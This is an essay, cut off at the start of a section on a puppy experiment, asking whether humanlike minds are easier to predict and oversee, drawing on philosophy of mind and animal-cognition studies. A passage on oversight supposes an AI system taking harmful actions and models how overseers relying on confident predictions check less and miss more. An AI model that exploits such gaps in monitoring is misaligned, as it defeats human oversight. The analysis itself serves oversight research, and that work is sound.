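# Whether similarity to human cognition makes a mind easier to predict and oversee

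## What the claim says and how to test it

People routinely work out what someone else believes, wants or fears, and from that what they will probably do next. Psychologists call this skill mindreading, folk psychology or theory of mind. People use it mostly on each other, but also on pets, zoo animals and, lately, AI systems, which differ from humans in their materials, their history and perhaps their aims.

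Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that if developers built or trained an AI to think much as humans do, its overseers would find it easier to understand and control than an AI with an alien way of thinking. Overseers know from their own experience what tempts people and what people overlook when they are tired, so they would have some idea where to look for problems. The dispute over brain-like AI (AI that uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation without copying a particular brain) is partly about whether this is true.

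The rival claim is that likeness mainly makes observers overconfident. Observers expect a humanlike mind to behave as a human would, whether or not it does, and they stop checking because they feel they understand it. Both claims could be right. If likeness raised an observer's accuracy from 50% to 70% and her confidence from 50% to 95%, she would be better informed but worse calibrated, meaning that her confidence would be a poorer match for how often she is right. A fair test therefore has to measure both accuracy and calibration.

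People do have the habit behind the rival claim. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three flat shapes moving about, and almost all the viewers described it in human terms, as fighting or chasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the experiment as one reason to worry about anthropomorphism, the unwarranted attribution of human qualities to other things. The experiment shows how readily people describe things in human terms, but not that they would go on to predict the shapes' movements badly.

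### Four kinds of likeness

"Humanlike" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using different meanings. A mind can be humanlike in its architecture, function, motives or upbringing. Architecture is how a mind's parts are built and connected. Function is what a mind or one of its parts does, whatever it is made of. Motives are the goals a mind pursues. Upbringing is what it has lived through or trained on, including how much of that involved humans.

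Two systems can easily be similar in one of these ways and not in others. A pocket calculator shares one function with an accounts clerk and nothing else. A human con artist shares his victim's architecture, most of his functions and possibly his upbringing, but his different motives cost the victim his savings. Upbringing can also change what a mind does while its ancestry stays fixed. Captive great apes learn to point, use tools and sign in ways that their wild relatives do not.

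It also matters how a likeness arose. Homology is likeness inherited from a common ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees both use tools, for example, and are usually thought to have inherited the underlying abilities from their shared ancestor. Convergence is likeness that arose separately because similar problems favoured similar solutions. Wings are the standard example. A bat's wing is built on elongated fingers, a bird's is a modified forelimb, and an insect's grows out of its outer skeleton, but all are stiff enough to produce lift.

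Minds may converge too. Western scrub jays hide food in many places and remember what they hid, where, and how long ago, which lets them avoid going back for worms that will have rotted. Cuttlefish seem to remember their meals in a similar way. The two lineages separated more than 550 million years ago, so if their memories really are of the same kind, that kind of memory probably evolved twice.

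The distinction matters for prediction. Relatives inherit many traits together, so homology gives some reason to expect further similarities that nobody has looked for yet. Convergence gives much less reason to expect them. Someone who learns that a bat flies can infer that it has a surface that produces lift, but would be wrong to infer that it has feathers. Convergence is also harder to establish. The philosopher Paul Griffiths points out that it requires knowing which problem a trait evolved to solve, and researchers seldom know that about complicated mental abilities. A language model's similarity to people fits neither category well, because it comes from training on what people wrote.

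### Three ways to forecast a mind

Prediction by simulation is forecasting what another mind will do by imagining what one would do in its place. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this into a general account of mindreading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out its three stages. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move first pretends to have his position and aims, and uses her own decision-making to choose a move. She then recognises the result, say taking the bishop, as a decision. Finally, she attributes that decision to him. She doesn't need a theory of how people choose moves, because her own decision-making produces the prediction.

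Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected in 1987 that simulating a person must still depend on a theory. Somebody who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind relies on what she knows about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be a person should be any different. Goldman and the philosopher Jane Heal replied that the bridge is a bad comparison. A simulator who differs radically from her target does need a theory, but one who resembles it in the relevant respects only has to run the same sort of process. This reply is probably the best theoretical support for the claim about humanlike AI, because if simulation works only between similar minds, making AI more similar to us should make simulation work better.

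It also raises a difficulty, which Frank Jackson pointed out in 1999. The simulator now has to assume that the target resembles her, and that assumption looks like a piece of theory. One answer is that the resemblance only has to exist, and nobody has to know about it. That may well be right as an account of how people read other people, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because simulation gives an answer whether or not the resemblance exists. Anyone can see that simulating a bridge is silly, but an overseer simulating a chimpanzee, or a chatbot that writes fluent English, may not notice anything wrong.

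Even between humans, simulation leads to egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others what they themselves would think or want. In the curse of knowledge, for instance, people assume that others know what they know. These errors arise because a simulator starts by assuming that the other person's mind holds what hers does, and it takes effort to set aside her own beliefs and preferences where they differ. Shaun Gallagher, a critic of simulation theory, objects that human motives and beliefs are too varied for simulation to be reliable. Its defenders answer that people see and reason in much the same way, and that observers do make these mistakes where people differ. If so, simulation relies mostly on shared ways of seeing and reasoning, and most of its errors come from differences in motive and knowledge. Heal adds that simulation works only for reasoned steps from one thought to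 the next. To predict how a friend will behave after taking an unfamiliar drug, for example, one has to know what the drug does.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI risk in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drew a warning from this limit. He granted that consulting one's own brain works well for predicting other humans, the only powerful intelligences our ancestors ever met, but thought it misleading for any other process that produces well-fitted solutions. His example was William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian who inferred a designer from the intricate order of living things. Darwin later explained that order by natural selection, which has no thoughts to simulate. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite mistake of expecting an AI to fail as a simple machine does, by misunderstanding its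 instructions. Yudkowsky's warning matters more the more alien a mind is, and it gives no reason to distrust simulation of a mind that shares our functions and motives, if such a mind exists.

Prediction by rationality means forecasting what an agent will do by asking what would best serve its goals given its beliefs. Dennett proposed this method and calls it the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies the idea to AI alignment, quotes his description of it. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Under the design stance, by contrast, one predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven because somebody designed it to. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988)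 counts anything that observers can predict with the intentional stance as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

So this route requires only that the agent pursue its goals competently, not that its mind be similar to ours. We can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen without knowing how the program works. But the prediction is only as good as the guess about the agent's goals, and if that guess is wrong, the agent's competence makes things worse. The predictions also become less detailed as the agent improves. A club player facing a far stronger program can predict that she will lose, but has very little idea which moves will beat her.

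Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argues from the mistakes that observers make about other people, such as expecting them to be more rational than they are. An observer who used her own mind as a model should reproduce the other person's irrational errors. Observers often don't, so Saxe concludes that they rely at least partly on a rough theory of how minds work. This would help somewhat with overseeing minds unlike ours, because observers can revise a theory more easily than they can change how their own minds work.

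Another way to predict an agent is from the record of how it, or others of its kind, have behaved before. This doesn't require the agent's mind to be similar to ours or sensible. A keeper with ten years of notes on one elephant can say when it is likely to charge without any view on what it is like to be an elephant. But she needs enough observations, and the future has to resemble the past. The pattern may break when an elephant moves to a new enclosure or a piece of software is updated, and the record can miss rare acts even when nothing changes. If an agent does something terrible at random once in every 10,000 actions, there is about a 90% chance that a log of 1,000 actions contains no instance of it.

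### Inferring a mind from what it does

Two of these routes, simulation and rationality, depend on some idea of what is going on inside the other mind. With animals, the main evidence for that is behaviour. Comparative psychologists, who study minds across species, have argued for over a century about how much behaviour can prove about a mind.

Much of the argument concerns Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports it, the rule forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan had a dog that learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. He thought the dog had discovered the trick by accident and then repeated what worked, so its behavior could be explained without assuming that it understood latches.

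In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Fitzpatrick finds four versions of the rule in use. The strictest bans all mental explanations of animal behaviour. The second requires researchers to adopt the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. The third only forbids them to accept a sophisticated explanation until they have ruled out less sophisticated ones. The weakest is a caution for students. Fitzpatrick rejects all four. He argues that researchers should stay undecided when two explanations fit the data equally well, and that a standing preference for the less sophisticated one makes them more likely to deny animals abilities that they have. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls this mistake anthropodenial.

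De Waal and the philosopher Elliott Sober have a more constructive objection, based on common descent. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees share a behaviour, such as making up after a fight, and that a certain psychological mechanism produces it in humans. If chimpanzees have the same mechanism, one evolutionary change in a shared ancestor explains both cases. If they don't, the behaviour must have evolved twice by different means. The first explanation needs fewer changes, so other things being equal it is more likely to be right. De Waal (2011) uses reconciliation as an example in *What is an animal emotion?*. When he first described chimpanzees kissing and embracing after fights, he came under pressure to write "postconflict reunions with mouth-to-mouth contact" instead.

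This argument is strongest for apes and weakens as species become more distantly related to humans. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, would say that a chimpanzee is afraid if it stares at a snake, utters soft alarm calls and edges away. For a fruit fly that backed away from something harmful, they would accept the simplest explanation available. They concede that no firm line marks where two species become related closely enough. The argument does not apply to AI at all, because a computer program and a human have no common ancestor in which the single change could have occurred. Any reason to think that an AI behaves like a person for a person's reasons must therefore come from elsewhere.

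Morgan may have had a better case than his critics allow. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) reconstruct his reasoning from the assumptions that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both hold, behavior that the lower faculty can produce is no evidence that a higher one evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober stop short of endorsing the canon, and neither assumption obviously holds for a trained network. Working scientists may also not hold the view that philosophers attack. In a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, respondents did not seem to use the canon to divide simple associative learning from "real" cognition.

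### Borrowing the methods for AI

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that researchers who run psychological tests on AI are repeating the early history of animal psychology and should adopt its precautions. It warns against both overstating and understating how similar AI is to humans.

Research on dogs shows how a test can lead people to underestimate a mind. In one test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work suggested that the dogs had been following the container, and several other measures now indicate that they do keep track of hidden objects. Similarly, earlier language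 models, the AI systems that process and produce text, did badly on sums with very large numbers, which looked like a poor understanding of arithmetic. But a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may arrive as a single symbol instead of separate digits. People would not have guessed this cause by imagining themselves doing the sum. When researchers reduced the problem, the models' scores rose a good deal.

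Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, illustrates the opposite error. He seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues his owner gave unconsciously. Voudouris and his co-authors compare him to image-recognition networks that matched or beat people at naming objects, then failed on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The failures showed that the networks relied heavily on surface features such as texture, although their high scores had suggested a humanlike way of seeing.

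Both stories illustrate that the same behaviour can have quite different causes. One remedy is what the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues call signature testing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on comparative cognition. The researcher records an animal's whole pattern of errors, limits and biases, not only whether it passes a test, and asks which mechanism would produce that pattern. Two minds that make the same unusual errors are more likely to work the same way than two that merely pass the same test. The Animal-AI Testbed of 2019 gave artificial agents 300 tasks adapted from animal experiments, and a 2022 study compared AI agents with children aged six to ten on the same testbed. The agents of that time did about as well as the children on basic navigation but worse on hidden objects and detours. Those results are now old, but the approach can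 still show where two minds are alike, which a single overall score cannot do.

### What a good forecast is worth

Predicting a mind, understanding its internals and overseeing it are three different things. Overseeing an agent means noticing when it acts badly or is about to, and being able to stop or correct it. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses to the second but can't prevent them. An engineer can read every number inside a neural network without knowing which representations those numbers form (a representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a brain or network encodes something). A farmer can oversee a bull quite well with a strong fence without knowing anything about its brain.

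Prediction still helps oversight when checking takes a lot of time. In an invented example, an AI system takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. Its overseer can stop any harmful action she examines, but she has time to examine only 100 actions.

| How she chooses what to check | Checks | Harmful share of those checked | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 5% | 5 | 45 |
| By good predictions | 100 | 30% | 30 | 20 |
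| By good predictions, with fewer checks | 40 | 30% | 12 | 38 |
| By worthless predictions, with fewer checks | 40 | 5% | 2 | 48 |

Good predictions let her catch six times as many bad actions. If she then trusts them so much that she makes only 40 checks, at the same hit rate, she catches 12 and loses most of the gain. With fewer than 17 checks, she would do worse than someone picking 100 actions at random. The last row shows the case that the rival claim describes, in which she feels she has insight and has given up the checks, but the insight was never useful.

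A real forecaster who cut back on checks would presumably drop her least suspicious cases first, so her hit rate would rise and she would lose less than the table suggests. But the harmful acts might come precisely from the ways in which the system is unlike her, in which case a search guided by human expectations could do worse than chance. She can guard against that by choosing 20 of her 100 checks at random. She would make about five fewer catches, but over many rounds she would learn how much her predictions were missing.

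### Comparing the cases

Apes and monkeys, dogs and wolves, crows, octopuses, language models, vision networks trained on brain data and proposed brain-like AI each resemble humans in some of the four ways and not in others. Comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. In which senses is the mind like a human one? What did people predict from the likeness, ideally before they knew the answer? How accurate were the predictions, and did the observers' confidence match that accuracy? What do keepers or developers do to oversee it? The last question is easy to skip, but safeguards show how far people trust their own predictions, as when those who know an animal well still keep a fence between it and themselves.

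The main difficulty in interpreting the answers is that likeness, familiarity and selective breeding tend to occur together. Dogs are fellow mammals, live in people's homes, and have been bred for generations, in part to get along with humans. Any of the three might explain why someone reads a dog well. Breeding can act fast. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, cite an experiment in which two generations of selection produced lines of guppies whose relative brain size differed by 9%, though they caution that two generations are too few to be sure the difference is inherited. They also point out that comparisons across species have to allow for shared ancestry and that correlations found this way can't establish causes. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for instance, share too much ancestry to count as two independent tests. Chatbots raise a similar problem,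 since someone who talks to one every day may predict it well from its past behavior alone but credit its similarity to her. The more useful comparisons vary one of these factors while holding others constant. For example, when researchers raise wolves by hand in the same way as dogs, the two differ in breeding but hardly at all in upbringing.

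## How well people read monkeys and apes

Monkeys and apes share more of our architecture than any other animals do. Their brains have the same main parts as ours, connected in much the same way, and the muscles in a macaque's face correspond to those in a human face. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos some 6 to 7 million years ago, and from those of macaques perhaps 25 to 33 million years ago. If shared architecture makes a mind easier to predict, people should read monkeys and apes well, even with no experience of them.

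Researchers have mostly tested whether people can tell an animal's state from its face, gestures or voice, which is a more modest task than predicting its behavior. But someone who mistakes a threat for a greeting will probably also be wrong about what the animal will do next.

### Macaque faces

Barbary macaques are monkeys of North Africa and Gibraltar that tourists like to feed and photograph. In *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017) tested 124 people online on what the macaques' facial expressions mean. Thirty-four were naive, meaning they had never worked with primates. Another 46 were equally inexperienced but first studied six labelled photographs. The other 44 were experts who had worked with Barbary macaques for at least two months.

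Everyone then saw the same 16 photographs, four for each of four emotional states, and chose one of eight options for each photograph. The options were friendly, distressed and aggressive, each with a "very" version that counted as the same answer, plus neutral and "other". The table's last column gives the expected score from picking among the eight options at random.

| State of the macaque | Naive | Shown pictures first | Experts | Random choice |
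|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 39% | 48% | 78% | 25% |
| Distressed | 24% | 39% | 47% | 25% |
| Friendly | 23% | 33% | 36% | 25% |
| Neutral | 60% | 79% | 85% | 12.5% |

Maréchal and colleagues take 50% as chance and conclude that the two inexperienced groups beat it only on neutral faces. That figure looks too high, since it fits a choice between only two answers. Against a lower chance level, the naive group also beat chance on aggressive faces. But they called 39% of the aggressive faces aggressive, and 40% of the distressed ones. So they could usually tell a neutral face from an expressive one, but could not tell a threat from a sign of fear. The experts called 78% of the aggressive faces aggressive, and 22% of the distressed ones.

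Mistaking a threat for something harmless is dangerous. Naive people read 37.5% of the aggressive faces as friendly or neutral, compared with 21% for those who had studied the pictures and 7% for the experts. Studying the pictures removed most of the "neutral" answers, but the "friendly" ones stayed at about 15%. One of the macaque's threats is probably easy to mistake for a friendly face. The monkey raises its eyebrows, stares and pushes its lips forward into a round shape. One of the researchers often heard tourists in Morocco say that a monkey doing this was blowing them a kiss. The tourists tended to copy the face, and the monkey then usually attacked them or left.

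Another misleading expression is the bared-teeth display, in which a macaque pulls back the corners of its lips and shows its teeth. It looks like a human smile, but a macaque does it when it is frightened or giving way to a stronger animal. Since the Dutch ethologist Jan van Hooff proposed it in the 1970s, some researchers have thought that the human smile descends from this display. A signal that the animal won't fight could gradually have become a greeting between equals. Even if the two expressions share an origin, an observer who reads the display as a smile will mistake fear or submission for friendliness.

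The naive group called 22% of the distressed faces friendly. They called even more of them aggressive, perhaps because people also associate bared teeth with snarling dogs. Not all of these errors involve the smile, because the distressed photographs also included yawning, which can be a sign of anxiety in macaques.

Even the experts took 53% of the friendly faces for distressed ones. The friendly face involves rapid smacking of the lips or tongue, which a still photograph can't capture, so the experts would probably have done better with a live animal. But the test may overstate their skill in another respect. Macaque specialists decided which answers were correct, and for some of the photographs they did not know what had been happening at the time, so the experts' scores partly measure agreement with other experts. Scoring each guess against what the monkey did next would have been a harder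 test. Participants also didn't report how sure they were, so their calibration is unknown.

Averaged over the four states, the naive group scored 36%, those who had seen the pictures 50%, and the experts 62%. The three groups' cognitive architecture was equally similar to the macaques', so something else must explain the differences, most likely familiarity with macaques.

### First impressions of macaques

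People did better when the test used the animals' recorded behaviour. Clark, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of first impression judgements in interspecies interactions*, asked 227 people to rate photographs of 17 Barbary macaques with neutral expressions for traits such as trustworthiness, dominance and cuteness. They compared the ratings with field observations of the same monkeys. The monkeys that looked trustworthy had been less aggressive (a correlation of −0.75, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and those that looked dominant had been more aggressive (0.55). People seem to have relied partly on face shape, since they rated broad faces as more dominant and less trustworthy.

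However, the raters could not tell males from females, and their ratings of dominance had no reliable relationship with the monkeys' actual rank. The sample was also small, at seventeen monkeys. The ratings are averages over many people, which cancel out individual mistakes, so they don't show how accurate one person would be alone, such as a tourist deciding whether to hold out a piece of bread.

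The participants also said how close they would go to each monkey, and chose shorter distances for the ones that looked cute, trustworthy and subordinate. But these distances were not significantly related to how close people and the same monkeys actually came to each other over 11 months at the field site (−0.24, p = 0.35). The monkeys' rank predicted the actual distances much better. The dominant monkeys came closest to people, probably because most encounters involved food and dominant animals get to it first.

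The null result suggests that a good impression of a monkey is of limited use when the monkey chooses the distance. It doesn't prove that visitors ignore their impressions, because the people who rated the photographs were not the tourists at the site, and distance depends on the monkey as well as the human.

### Ape gestures

Untrained people's most impressive results have come from reading ape gestures. In *Towards a great ape dictionary*, Graham and Hobaiter (2023) analysed the answers of 5,656 people who had completed an online game and had never worked with primates. Each person watched 20 short clips, which showed ten common gestures made once by a chimpanzee and once by a bonobo, and picked one of four meanings for each. A big, loud scratch, for instance, is a request for grooming. People chose correctly 52% of the time from the clip alone and 57% when a line of text described the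 situation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They beat chance on every gesture except shaking an object, which can be an invitation to sex, a request for grooming or a demand to move away.

The correct answers in this study have a firmer basis than those in the macaque study, because researchers had earlier watched which response made an ape stop gesturing and took that response to be what the ape had wanted.

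Graham and Hobaiter leave open how people understand ape gestures. Humans may have inherited the gestures, and earlier work found that one- to two-year-olds who cannot yet talk use more than 50 gestures from the ape repertoire. Or people may work out the meanings, helped by having bodies and social goals similar to those of apes, and because some gestures look like the action the ape wants. An inherited vocabulary would be useless for understanding minds unrelated to ours, but working out meanings from shared goals might still succeed if the goals really were shared.

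A later replication makes the result look weaker. In *Exploring the Guessing-Game Experimental Paradigm*, Kuleshova, Ćwiek and colleagues (2026) showed the same clips to 202 people but had them type what they thought each gesture meant. Coders scored the 4,062 answers from 0, for an unrelated meaning, to 3, for the same meaning in the same words. Most answers were unrelated to the correct one. People did best on invitations to sex, requests for food and demands to move away, but only modestly well even on these, and describing the situation didn't help. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about humans "understanding" ape gestures were probably overstated.

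Strict scoring may account for some of the drop, but I would expect the missing options to account for more.

Someone who can see only that one ape wants the other to come closer can rule out "move away from me" and choose among the remaining answers. A keeper has no list of four meanings to choose from, but she knows the animals and saw what happened a minute ago, so her position is probably somewhere between the two experiments.

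Graham and Hobaiter also asked people how confident they were. Their average confidence was about 6, apparently on a ten-point scale, which roughly matches their accuracy of 52% to 57%. This is mildly encouraging about calibration, but an average can't show whether people were more confident in their correct answers.

### Judging emotion from calls

Listeners might interpret a species' calls correctly because it is closely related to humans, because its calls sound like human ones, or because they have heard it before. Recorded calls make these explanations easier to separate.

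Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations*, played 68 people the calls of humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to us, but bonobo calls can be an octave higher, so comparing the two can help separate the effect of relatedness from that of similar sound. In the harder of two tasks, listeners had to say whether each call came from a threatening, distressing or friendly situation. They did better than chance on all types of human and chimpanzee calls and on bonobo distress and friendly calls, but not on bonobo threats or any type of macaque call. In an easier yes-or-no task, they also beat chance on macaque distress and friendly calls.

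Evolutionary closeness to humans fits the gap between apes and macaques, but not people's failure to recognize bonobo threat calls. Acoustic similarity to human voices, at least as measured by computer, doesn't explain that failure either, since bonobo threat calls were not significantly further from human voices than chimpanzee threat calls across 16 acoustic features. Debracque and colleagues found no clear support for either explanation.

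Members of the same group later played these recordings to 30 listeners while measuring activity at the front of the brain. Their paper, *Categorization and discrimination of human and non-human primate affective vocalizations* (Debracque, Ceravolo and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on relatedness, because accuracy fell from human to ape to macaque calls. But in the harder task, listeners did significantly worse than chance on bonobo threats, so they must have been consistently taking them for something else. In the earlier experiment, people had often confused them with friendly calls. Pitch is a likely cause. Mammals' threats are usually lower than their cries of distress, but bonobos, which have short vocal tracts, threaten in a high voice. Expecting threats to be low therefore helps people with humans and chimpanzees but misleads them with bonobos, which are as closely related to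 us as chimpanzees are.

Familiarity could also explain why people do better with chimpanzees, since the public knows much less about bonobos. Scheumann, Hasting and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of familiarity more directly in *The Voice of Emotion across Species*. They played 28 men the sounds of human babies, dogs, chimpanzees and tree shrews, small mammals that none of the men could identify by ear. The men correctly judged the sounds of babies, and of dogs and chimpanzees in conflicts, but rated the friendly sounds of dogs and chimpanzees as roughly neutral. They took the tree shrews' fighting calls for something pleasant, apparently because the calls sounded like birds. Across the eight kinds of recording, accuracy rose with how often the men could name the species (a correlation of 0.72) and with how much time they had spent around it (0.82), though eight data points are few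 for a correlation.

That one is laughter, which chimpanzees produce when tickled, as children do. Human and ape laughter are acoustically similar enough that researchers have used the sounds to reconstruct the family tree. The men recognised only 7% of the chimpanzee laughter as coming from a primate, against 76% of the calls from fights. One man, a biology student who had taken a course on chimpanzee behaviour the week before, judged all the laughter correctly. Humans share the sound, its function and presumably the feeling behind it, but listeners still needed some familiarity with chimpanzees before the similarity helped them.

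The same experiment bears on prediction by simulation, because the men also rated how each sound made them feel. The chimpanzees' fighting calls left them neutral on average, yet they judged correctly that the situation was bad, so they did not need to feel bad themselves to answer correctly. The tree shrews' fighting calls gave them pleasant feelings and they misjudged the situation, so their own feelings were not a reliable guide either.

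People seem to hear how agitated an animal is more easily than whether its situation is good or bad. In *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022) played pairs of rhesus macaque calls to 113 people without experience of the species and 12 with it. Both groups picked the more agitated call more often than chance. This ability may be very old, since even crocodiles perceive distress in the cries of human babies, according to *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*. The results for calls also resemble those for macaque faces, where the naive group noticed that something was happening but not whether it was a threat.

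Close relatedness doesn't seem to be necessary for people to tell whether an animal's call expresses a positive or negative emotion. Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, lowered rats' ultrasonic calls into the range of human hearing, and people judged them correctly, although rats are much more distant relatives than macaques. Greenall, Cornu and colleagues (2022), in *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception*, found that familiarity and domestication both helped people judge the calls of hoofed animals. Together, the experiments make familiarity the best-supported explanation for how well people read animals. Relatedness may also help, but people tend to know more about apes than about monkeys, and nobody has fully separated the effects of relatedness and familiarity.

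### Relatedness and memory

Relatedness is a better predictor of what a species can do. ManyPrimates, an international collaboration of primate researchers, tested this on short-term memory. Its pilot paper, *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, defines short-term memory as holding information for several seconds without manipulating it. *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022) reports the collaboration's tests of 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30.

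Closely related species performed more alike, and relatedness explained much more of the variation than ecology or social life did. None of 11 measures of how a species lives, such as group size, diet and home range, predicted its score. A zoo could therefore make a reasonable guess about an untested species' memory from the scores of its nearest relatives. The collaboration cautions that relatives also tend to live in similar ways, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

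Part of what related species share may be brain size. van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, reanalysed the data and found that species with larger brains did better, as had an earlier study of self-control in 36 species. The correlation grew stronger as they removed species with few animals tested, and was nearly perfect among the 11 species with at least ten animals tested. Brain size relative to body size did not predict performance.

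But the larger-brained species already did better with no delay, when there was hardly anything to remember, and their lead did not grow with longer delays. The cup test therefore probably measures attention as well as memory. Either way it measures ability, and an overseer also needs to know what the animal wants. For example, a keeper might know that a chimpanzee will remember where she put the keys but not know whether it is angry with her.

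### Managing the risk

Researchers who study tourists and macaques mostly recommend keeping the two apart. Maréchal and colleagues doubt that noticeboards are enough, and suggest expert guides and a safe distance. Cui, Ren and Xu (2021), in *The Escalating Effects of Wildlife Tourism on Human–Wildlife Conflict*, gave similar advice after interviews at a monkey park in Hainan, China, where staff use food to attract wild rhesus macaques. They concluded that the feeding and close contact had made the monkeys less wary of people and more aggressive. Such changes make it harder to predict the monkeys' behaviour from records of what they did before.

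Chimpanzees are a harder case, because an adult is stronger than a person of the same size and has large canine teeth. Zoos generally use "protected contact", in which staff feed and train adult chimpanzees through mesh and shut them in another room before going in to clean. Staff still need to read the animals, for example when deciding which ones can live together, but they avoid depending on those readings for their own safety.

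Such barriers could be a response to unpredictability or to the harm a single error can do. To illustrate how much the harm matters with invented numbers, suppose a keeper reads her chimpanzees so well that only one visit in 10,000 would end in an attack. If she went in twice a day for 20 years, or 14,600 times, the chance of at least one attack would be about 77%. People accept a much higher risk of attack from a pet cat because a cat can do little more than scratch them.

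The treatment of young chimpanzees supports the same conclusion. Sanctuaries that take in orphaned infants commonly let staff carry and play with them, then reduce contact as they grow up. An infant isn't obviously easier to read than an adult the same keeper has known for 15 years, but it can do much less damage. The comparison is imperfect because adults also compete for rank, so their motives change along with their strength.

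Long acquaintance does not remove the danger. In 2009 Travis, a 14-year-old chimpanzee raised by a Connecticut woman in her home, mauled a friend of hers whom he had known for years. One case doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but a record can miss rare acts like this one. A lock can also fail to protect people if somebody forgets to use it, but a keeper can check a lock much more easily than a chimpanzee's mood.

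## Dogs compared with wolves

Dogs are much more distant relatives of ours than chimpanzees are, yet people trust them in their homes. Relatedness to humans can't explain this, and neither can the general architecture of a dog's brain, because wolves have nearly the same architecture and are risky to keep at home. Dogs descend from wolves, and the two still interbreed. They differ mainly in breeding and, usually, in upbringing, so comparing them helps separate the effects of breeding and upbringing from those of brain architecture.

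Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, distinguish domestication from taming. Domestication happens to a population over generations, as the animals that fit in with human life have more offspring, whether or not people choose the mates. Taming happens to one animal during its life. A hand-raised wolf is tame but not domesticated. Feral dogs are domesticated, but they are untamed and often react to human attention with fear or aggression. Udell and colleagues estimate that feral and other untamed dogs make up about three quarters of the world's dogs, so domestication alone doesn't make a dog tame.

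### Following a pointing finger

Most research on what breeding adds uses the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the animal see which, then gives a hint, such as pointing at the right one. The animal may choose only one container, so an animal that guesses will be right about half the time. In some trials the experimenter gives no hint, to check that the animal isn't finding the food by smell.

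The anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2002. They first tested 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees with an obvious hint, in which a person looked at the correct container, reached towards it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of the dogs used the hint reliably, but only two of the chimpanzees did.

The researchers then gave three kinds of hint about where food was hidden to seven adult dogs and seven adult wolves, all raised by humans. Every dog beat chance with at least one kind of hint. No individual wolf beat chance with any kind, though the wolves as a group did when the person both looked and pointed. Five wolves did as well as five dogs when the animals could see where the food went, so poor memory did not explain the wolves' results. Puppies also followed hints, and those raised in a kennel with a few minutes of human contact a day did no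 worse than those raised in families.

Hare's group concluded that dogs acquired the skill during domestication, which would make it a case of convergence with humans. This explanation became known as the domestication hypothesis.

However, *Human-Socialized Wolves Follow Diverse Human Gestures… And They May Not Be Alone* (Udell, Spencer and colleagues, 2012) points out that the wolves had taken the test from behind a fence and the dogs had not. *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (Udell, Dorey and Wynne, 2008) had already reported a different result with a harder hint, in which a person points from a distance for a few seconds and lowers her arm before the animal chooses. Six of eight wolves with long experience of people followed the hint. Pet dogs did well indoors, but most of those tested outdoors failed, as did most shelter dogs. According to a summary in Faunalytics'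 *What Separates Dogs from Wolves?*, pet dogs also failed when they were tested behind a fence. The fence might therefore account for much of what Hare's group had attributed to the wolves' breeding.

Where the containers stand can matter too. Clark and Leavens (2021), in *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) on two versions*, found that dogs tested with a barrier did better when the containers were in their direct line of sight than when they were further out. Researchers usually test apes with a barrier, so the same doubt applies to some comparisons between dogs and apes. The wolf results also come from very few animals. Udell and colleagues counted only 35 wolves tested in about a decade.

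### The puppy experiment

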